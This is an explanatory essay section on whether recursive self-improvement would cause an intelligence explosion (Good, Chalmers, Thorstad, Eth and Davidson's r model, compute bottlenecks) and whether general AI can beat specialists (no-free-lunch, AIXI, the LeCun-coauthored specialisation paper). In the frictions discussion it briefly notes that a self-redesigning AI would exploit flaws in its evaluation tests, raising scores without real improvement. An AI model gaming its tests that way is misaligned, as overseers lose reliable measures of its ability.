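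Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion depends on step 4, most of which he left unstated. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better than itself, then 2.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its maker, yet none is ever 22% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that Good's inference can fail if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some input holds up the loop.

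The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

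Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers supports with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed the computer, while the average person designed almost nothing important.

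Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this argument much too weak. Harris's *Summary* of the paper, written for the Global Priorities Institute, gives Thorstad's two objections. First, the Turing example shows at most that the thesis held at one point on the scale, but an explosion needs it to hold at every point on the way up. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design the first computer.

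Even if the thesis were true at every level, it would determine only how much each generation improves on the last, not how long a generation takes. With gains of 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations, which is about six years if a generation takes a month and 73 years if it takes a year.

Supporters also disagree about what kind of machine would start an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue that the AGI must be able to understand its own design and compete with the best human researchers. A machine just clever enough to run a household would be an AGI by a minimal definition, but it would not start an explosion, because progress would still depend on how fast people think. So even these two supporters do not infer an explosion from AGI defined as broad competence at the median human level.

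They would also count a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level as an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. Thorstad argues against a much faster kind of growth. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

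Thorstad's warning about such curves comes from demography. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Proponents of an intelligence explosion therefore need more evidence than a few years of acceleration to show that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude.

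### Counting doublings

The model in general use today replaces "intelligence" with software, which is easier to measure. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed the same. "Software" here means everything besides hardware that makes AI better, including network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Software doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much cognitive work.

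Let r be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has ever done on it. The result then takes four steps:

1. Doubling the software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The new research needed therefore also grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next.
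3. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software doubles the amount of research done per month.
4. Time is the research needed divided by the speed of research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 2, the factor is 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71. The doublings get shorter, and their lengths add up to 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 times the length of the first. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so this is hyperbolic growth with a singularity in the strict sense. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

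The table shows how much depends on r, assuming that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32 times better (5 doublings) | Time to about 1,000 times better (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
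| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

A fizzle can still be fast at first. At r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson guessed that this was similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, including the gains from growing hardware. No real process reaches infinity, either. With fixed hardware there must be some best possible software, and r has to fall to zero as AI approaches it, so in practice it matters how many doublings happen before r drops below 1.

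The model also has less to do with superintelligence than its name suggests. It describes growth in the amount of research labour, which could come entirely from running more copies of the same AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention the additional assumption that explosive growth in intelligence would require: an AI's intelligence must go on rising without limit as its effective training compute grows. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and "effective" compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

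Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because AI might rapidly get better at making AI algorithms more efficient without improving much at the wider range of tasks that matter to the economy.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human research has the same kind of returns. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Across computer algorithms in general, for example, median efficiency on large problems improved by about 28% a year, while US employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

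They put more weight on an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such figures leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, and this effect might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double r again. These adjustments bring their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

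All of this progress took place while computing power was growing rapidly, which may explain some of it. More chips allow more experiments, and each new scale of hardware makes new, easy discoveries possible. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". But in the table above, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at the low end of their range and 3.3 months at the high end. Both the upward adjustments and the cut are based on judgement rather than data.

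The latest calibration, by Cunningham and colleagues, concerns the present, when people still do much of the research. They describe AI progress in terms of elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, usually by making them harder to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with the search. The indirect effect equals the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself when the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1. If AI did all the research, this would be the same condition as r greater than 1.

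To quantify this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Over a ten-point rise, research productivity would grow by a factor of 4.0 at 15% per point and 2.4 at 9%.

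The team concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. This is consistent with an r above 1, which describes what would happen once human researchers were no longer needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the transition to that point. In its model, technical progress gets more research out of each unit of compute and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Research needs all of its tasks done, so the human-only ones can hold up the rest. Two technologies that improve efficiency equally fast could therefore have very different effects, depending on how quickly they remove the remaining human-only tasks.

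### Harder ideas and physical limits

Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

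The r model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the chip example does much less damage to the case for an explosion than it seems to. In those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings, which suggests an r of around 5. Eth and Davidson give similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they warn that both may be too high. So r was still far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Chip progress did not explode, because people did the research and the number of researchers did not double every time chip capacity did. Harder ideas prevent an explosion only if each doubling of software takes more than twice as much research as the last.

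Genewein and colleagues give a related answer, which is that a company could add AI researchers much faster than human ones. Training more human researchers is expensive and takes years. If keeping up the pace required eighteen times as many researchers, a company with cheap AI researchers could start them within hours by taking chips from other work. They also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, at which rate the same budget would pay for eighteen times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months. They limit this argument to the thinking part of research, since the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for results.

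Thorstad's second objection, about bottlenecks, starts from that limit. AI progress depends on search, computation, storage and many smaller components, and if one essential component is hard to improve, it limits the speed of overall progress. Loosemore and Goertzel had already replied to several similar worries, which they took from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg.

They argued that an AGI able to understand its own design would attract as much investment as it could use, partly because no government would want a rival to have it first. AGI research was short of funds in 2011, and they predicted an investment boom like the internet boom of the late 1990s. They were right about the boom. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.

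Their reply about slow experiments is weaker. An AGI that wants better chips may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but they reply that a cleverer experimenter might find a quicker experiment that answers the same question. That is possible, but they concede that nobody can fully know it in advance, which is hard to reconcile with their promise of a "clear refutation". Eth and Davidson avoid the chip-making problem by considering only software, but software research needs experiments too.

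Thorstad's third objection is that growth faces physical and financial limits. Packing more transistors into the same space takes ever more money and energy. Growth must therefore end somewhere, but we can't infer where from the existence of such limits. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the ceiling should be just above the human level. They expect the first AI able to automate AI research to have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Their argument makes an early ceiling less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't establish how quickly r would fall as growth approached the ceiling.

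Finally, Thorstad argues that capability grows much more slowly than hardware. One of the best chips of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and one of the best of 2022 had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

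This is strong evidence against reading the r model as a forecast of intelligence. A thousandfold increase in research labour may mean ten modest steps in ability, one for each doubling. However, slow gains in ability do not by themselves stop the loop, because extra copies of an AI add to research even if none of them is cleverer. Whether performance has risen steadily or exponentially also depends partly on the units, as with the curves of Wang, Liu and Dougherty. An Elo rating in chess, for example, rises by the same amount each time the odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor.

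Thorstad argues more generally that the burden of proof lies with supporters of sustained hyperbolic growth. He considers such growth extraordinary, and therefore improbable until they produce correspondingly strong evidence. An estimate of r that runs from 0.5 to 2 does not meet that standard, but it is also too high to support his view that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

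### When computing power is the scarce input

Economists have studied compute for experiments more closely than any other bottleneck. In the r model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. But if they all need the same chips to test their ideas, the extra researchers might add very little.

Whitfill and Wu represent this with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity production function. Let K be research compute, L cognitive labour, γ the weight on compute, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The amount of effective research is then

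F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

With equal weights and σ = 0.5, this simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). If compute is fixed at 1, one unit of labour gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82, and a thousand give just under 2. However many AI researchers the company adds, the shortage of compute keeps output from more than doubling.

The next table gives the output for other values of σ, again with equal weights and compute fixed at 1.

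| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a software explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then explode only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have set off an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

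But the ceiling can be high. It is 16 times the original output at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. The condition σ < 1 rules out growth towards infinity but still allows a large and sudden acceleration, which might be all that matters to the people who live through it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and research labour are easy to substitute for each other. The first estimate was 2.58, so more research labour could make up for a lack of chips.

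Their other version measures compute by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, despite cheaper chips. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is theoretically impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

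The data are not good enough to show which version is right. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They call research compute their coarsest variable. This assumption affects the second estimate most, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate measures only how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. However, if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

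A practical disagreement about whether AI research needs full-scale experiments underlies the statistics. Eth and Davidson think it may not. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and choose more informative experiments, and each gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this last benefit disappears if a company uses better algorithms to build larger frontier models, because a frontier-sized experiment then takes the same share of its chips as before.

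Training time raises a similar problem, because a new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more powerful. They expect retraining to delay an explosion but probably not prevent one, though they treat this too as an open question.

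### Other routes to superintelligence

An explosion is only one way AI could surpass the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could happen in parallel and reinforce one another.

The simplest route is to keep scaling up compute, models and data. The team multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. If that rate merely held for ten more years, without accelerating, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. A second route is a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or computing hardware modelled on neurons, which the team considers almost impossible to forecast.

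Large groups of AGIs might also become superintelligent even if no single AGI did, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Copies of one model can communicate much faster than people, but nobody knows whether near-identical agents would gain as much from collaborating as people with different skills do.

The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, which the team defines more broadly than in the r model. AI can improve the code and chip designs of its successors. It can also produce better data. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, learned from its own games without any change to its basic design. And groups of agents can specialise, which frees resources for further agents and further specialisation. The team compares these three processes to genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the division of labour respectively, and says the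 last of these freed Einstein from farming or hunting for his food so that he could find general relativity.

If r is below 1, superintelligence could still arrive by the first three routes. It could come over years of steady growth, without an explosion, which would give people more time to study each generation of machines.

The team also lists seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, each with something that might offset it.

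| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality text runs out, perhaps within this decade | Simulations, self-play and data that AI generates |
| Money and natural resources | Chips, energy and investment cannot keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
| The current paradigm | Large pretrained networks prove insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
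| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort and larger experiments | Many cheap AI researchers with better hypotheses |
| The abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Large groups of AIs, or learning by interaction |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly and reliably | AI that helps to build tests and judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

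The evaluation problem is especially hard in recursive self-improvement, because an AI that redesigns itself needs a test of whether the new version is better. If the test has a flaw, strong optimisation will tend to exploit it, raising the system's score without improving its ability. Faster research makes this worse because it also makes tests uninformative sooner.

Deliberate slowdown differs from the other factors because it depends on what people decide. The team considers co-ordinated international limits difficult and perhaps unrealistic, but adds that a serious accident could change what is politically possible. The growth equations have no term for such decisions, so an r of 2 describes what would happen if nobody interfered.

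The team regards the size of each of these frictions as an open research question. The economists face much the same uncertainty. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and says the work so far rests on flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could measure and safely publish: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

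Better records of this kind would replace guesses such as Whitfill and Wu's constant one-third, but the main difficulty would remain. Staff, compute and algorithms have all grown together for a decade, so we can't tell from history alone how much progress would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing. A company could test this more directly by giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute and different numbers of AI assistants, then comparing what they discover.

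## Theorems and arguments on generalists and specialists

One can expect AGI to outperform every specialised system without expecting an intelligence explosion. Some critics think that mathematics rules out such an AGI. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Take a finite set of inputs, each with the answer "yes" or "no". A function f assigns an answer to every input. A learner A sees the correct answers for some inputs and then predicts the answer for an input it has not seen. Let c(A, f) be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For every learner A, however clever,

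average of c(A, f) over all functions f = 1/2.

Three inputs with two possible answers each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions, few enough to list. Suppose the learner sees the answers for inputs 1 and 2 and must predict the answer for input 3. The table shows how well three rules predict it.

| Answers for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Always predict "yes" | Repeat the answer for input 2 | Predict the opposite of input 2 |
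|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | wrong | wrong | right |
| no, yes, yes | right | right | wrong |
| yes, no, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, yes | right | right | wrong |

Each rule is right on four functions out of eight, and no other rule can do better or worse. The eight functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair differ only in their output for input 3. The learner sees the same data for both, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. The same pairing works for any number of inputs.

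The 1997 theorem makes the same point about search. Let a and b be two methods of looking for the highest value of a function, neither of which tries the same point twice. Let y be the list of values that a method finds in m tries. Then

Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all functions f. Averaged over every possible landscape, a method that climbs uphill finds the peak no sooner than one that climbs downhill.

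The online essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* uses the theorem against what it calls the meta-solver argument, which holds that it will be easier to build AGI and have it solve all our other problems than to solve each separately. The essay replies that if no model can be the best in every domain, a general model will inevitably have drawbacks in some of them.

But the theorem gives specialists no advantage either. On average over all functions, a learner designed for proteins is also right half the time. The theorem would count against general systems only if their weak areas included problems that people care about, and it doesn't show where those areas are.

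It also gives every function the same weight, and a small amount of regularity is enough to break the tie between the rules. Suppose the two constant functions in the table (all "no" and all "yes") each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The rule that repeats the last answer is then right two-thirds of the time, the rule that predicts the opposite is right one-third of the time, and the rule that always predicts "yes" is still right half the time.

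Most functions have no such structure. With 1,000 inputs there are 2^1000 possible lists of answers, and by the kind of counting Yampolskiy applied to explanations, fewer than one in a million of these lists can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Almost all the functions in the theorem's average are therefore indistinguishable from coin tosses, which an AI doesn't need to predict to be useful. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls such theorems uninteresting for a similar reason, because an AI only has to do well in almost all environments. Even that is too much to require if every mathematically possible environment counts. The AI only has to do well in environments it is likely to meet.

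The no free lunch theorem establishes that every learner needs some assumption about its problems, but it leaves open whether each field needs a different one. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity can serve many fields. Real data tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program could generate them, and neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. The team found that networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields, which would be nearly impossible if those data were random. They also found that language models favoured simple sequences even before training, when their weights were random.

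This explains how one kind of network can be competent in many fields. That kind of network need not be the best in any of them, because a specialist can add assumptions that hold only in its own field.

### The best agent on average

The Legg–Hutter score of intelligence builds the same preference for simplicity into its weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

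The sum runs over all computable environments μ, each a world with a way of rewarding what the agent π does in it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and there is a best general agent, AIXI.

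Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more on average, though it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. In an example with just three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, a generalist that earns 0.8 in each scores 0.7. A specialist that earns a perfect 1 in the third and 0.2 in the other two scores only 0.275, but it beats the generalist in the third.

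The DeepMind team says that a more specialised algorithm than AIXI, such as a large transformer (the type of network behind language models), may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. If the set of tasks keeps growing broader, AIXI must eventually overtake it, provided that both have learned from the same data. This condition matters because AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained model would confuse how well each learns with how much each has been taught. Any comparison between a general model and a specialist can go wrong in the same way.

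The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Translating between two languages takes a program of fixed length, and a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists often ignore the translator's length because it does not grow with the task, but Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of language may matter in practice. They also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Restricting the set of worlds would fix this, but it would require strong assumptions about what our world is like. A specialist is built on such assumptions and does well when they are true.

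### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, make the most forceful recent case for specialists in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They first argue that humans aren't truly general. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is easier than walking for computers. They think we call ourselves general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

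Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He represents the limit of what human learning can achieve at chess, yet writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people in general are bad at the game. They add that some animals navigate by echolocation, which people cannot do well.

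Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this view in December 2025. He wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and called brains "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues report his argument that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. David Deutsch also relies on the brain's universality to argue that people could understand any superintelligence.

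Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn anything computable. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which nobody can do. They also doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say it would hardly matter if it were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

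They are right that Hassabis's "enough time" hides the difficulty, since a person who needs a million years of calculation per move to match a chess engine will lose every game. But their point about the fraction of possible functions also applies to every machine. Ten yes/no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes/no answer to each combination. A machine with 1,000 bits of adjustable memory can represent at most 2^1000 of these, or about one in 17 million. With 300 inputs, a full table of answers would take 2^300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any computer people could build could represent only a negligible fraction of the functions. By this standard no person or machine is general, so the term can't be used to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

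The article *General intelligence* uses the more ordinary standard of comparison with other animals. It argues that we need to explain the extraordinary variety of things people have achieved in domains for which they have no instincts. People can be very general by this standard and still be poor at chess compared with a machine. So both sides can be right about the facts, and Carlsen's weakness against computers is evidence about how well he plays chess rather than how many kinds of things he can do.

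The idea that human intelligence isn't general is also not new to AGI researchers. Eric Baum made the claim in a chapter of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), edited by Goertzel and Wang. He reasoned that if a compact program solves many problems from some source, it must exploit a simple structure that they share, so it will also solve most new problems from that source. Evolution produced such programs for problems that arise in nature. Baum's argument explains why people can handle new situations, but it doesn't guarantee that they can solve problems with a different structure.

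### What focus buys

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that directs finite energy towards a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a different argument, because the theorem does not involve energy and would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

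The argument also assumes that a general AI divides its effort evenly among tasks. It could instead devote half its effort to the most common task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on without end, so that every task gets some. A specialist in the most common task would still put twice as much effort into it and so keep an advantage, but a finite one. The calculation also ignores the possibility that learning one task helps with another.

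Learning one task can help or hinder learning another. Machine-learning researchers call the harmful case negative transfer, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 survey for it. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, w. Task A works best with w = 1 and task B with w = −1, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training on both tasks together settles on w = 0, with an error of 1 on each, while two separate networks would have no error. A joint network can also reach zero error on both tasks if it has a second adjustable number and is told which task it is doing. Interference of this kind comes from a shortage of capacity, so it should shrink as networks grow.

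A generalist can be more accurate than a specialist when the specialist has little data from its own field. Suppose that a system must estimate some quantity from noisy measurements whose variance is 1. A specialist with ten measurements from its own field has an expected squared error of 1/10, or 0.1. A generalist pools 1,000 measurements from related fields, where the quantity is off by 0.1 on average, so its expected squared error is 0.1² + 1/1,000, or 0.011. The specialist becomes more accurate than this once it has more than about 90 measurements of its own, and with 1,000 its error is only 0.001.

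Engineers don't have to choose between generalists and specialists, because they can train a network on broad data first and then adjust it with data from one field. Goldfeder and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which systems acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise quickly.

Their evidence from actual systems is AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor that made dramatic gains and was designed and trained for a single scientific task. They think an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either. But they allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different queries to different parts of the network. Many large models work this way, and they regard this as an acknowledgement that generality has limits.

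The exception makes the claim hard to test. If a general model lost to AlphaFold, the result would support the theory, but if the model won, one could say that part of it had become a specialist. Such designs also have a purpose besides reducing interference. Genewein and colleagues cite them as a way to save computing power, because a model with a trillion parameters uses only some of them at a time.

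The biological analogy has a similar weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a generalist organism has traits for many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. However, an animal can't change its genes when it moves to a new environment, whereas a data centre can load one model for proteins, another for laundry, and a third when a new problem comes up.

The team proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. This demands more than AGI, which only has to match people. The team measures SAI by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to Wang's view that intelligence is the rate of learning. But the problem of deciding which tasks count remains, because the team leaves "useful" undefined and testers would still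 need to choose which skills to time. The paper also praises specialists, yet its goal is a system that can learn a very wide range of tasks.

### Hands and tools

The founders of AGI research never claimed that a general system would be best at every problem. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called some narrow AI programs "extremely successful at what they do". In 2007, Wang and Goertzel responded to the complaint that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones. They agreed that a special-purpose solution is often better on its own problem, but did not see this as an objection to AGI, because an AGI is for problems that no one has prepared for.

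Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the most efficient solutions are "almost always problem-specific", but that finding them is not the purpose of AI. If people know the best method for a problem and have the resources to run it, they should write an ordinary program. Intelligence is for cases where knowledge or computing power falls short, and a good enough answer is the most anyone can expect. He argues that better hardware won't change this, because there will always be problems for which a system lacks the knowledge or resources.

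He compares a general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any job, someone can design a tool that does it better than bare hands, but no set of tools can replace the hands that use them. The AGI he has in mind has a general core that stores a description of each tool, including the conditions it needs and the results to expect. The core chooses a tool, runs it, monitors the process and checks the result. When no tool fits, the core tackles the problem itself. It can also become an expert through experience, as a child grows up and learns a profession.

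With present-day engineering, a general system can do more than Wang's core needed to, because it can write a specialised program or train a specialised model when none exists. Genewein and colleagues imagine AI societies that replay many lifetimes of experience to fine-tune a specialist, run as many copies as the work needs and stop them afterwards. The ability to make specialists is also the best answer to the no-free-lunch objection to the meta-solver argument, because a general system doesn't have to be the best at every task if it can make a system that is.

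Whether such a system beats the specialists depends on what counts as part of it. If it is one trained network working alone, it may well lose to the chess engine. If it includes the engine, it can play the engine's moves and will do no worse, apart from the delay and the occasional mistake in choosing a tool. Suppose that a specialist solves 95% of the problems in its field and the general network alone solves 80%. If the general system hands nine problems in ten to the specialist and attempts the rest itself, it solves 93.5%, slightly fewer than the specialist. If the system also includes anything it could ever build, it can hardly lose to any program it has the means to build, but this is close to true by definition, and the specialised technique still produces the solutions.

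The same boundary problem arises with humans. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match a superintelligence on any task by building one and letting it do the task. To rule this out, they compare superintelligence with experts who have only the technology of 2010. A fair comparison between a general system and a specialist needs a similar rule about what each may use.

For anyone paying for the work, cost matters more than the boundary between generalists and specialists. If a general model does a task for 10 cents, and a specialist that costs $50,000 to build does it equally well for 0.1 cents, the specialist saves 9.9 cents per task and pays for itself after about 505,000 tasks. If the general model can build the specialist for $500, that number falls to about 5,050. Better general systems could therefore lead to more specialised programs rather than fewer.

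Cheaper computing can instead favour the general model. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, both running costs in the example would fall to a sixteenth of their original level after two years. If the specialist still cost $50,000 to build, because most of the money went on experts and data, it would need about 8 million tasks to pay for itself. Many buyers would then stay with the general model, even though the specialist would still be cheaper to run on each task.

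### The bitter lesson

People who expect general systems to beat specialised ones often appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that methods that improve with more computing power tend to outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but deny that it counts against specialists. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but the system may still benefit from working only on proteins.

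How much knowledge people build into a system is separate from how many domains it covers, although the two often go together. Examples exist of all four combinations of little or much built-in knowledge with narrow or broad coverage.

| | One domain | Many domains |
|---|---|---|
| People supply most of the knowledge | A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions | Cyc, a store of everyday facts that its makers wrote in a formal language |
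| The system learns most of it | AlphaZero, trained separately for each board game | A large language model |

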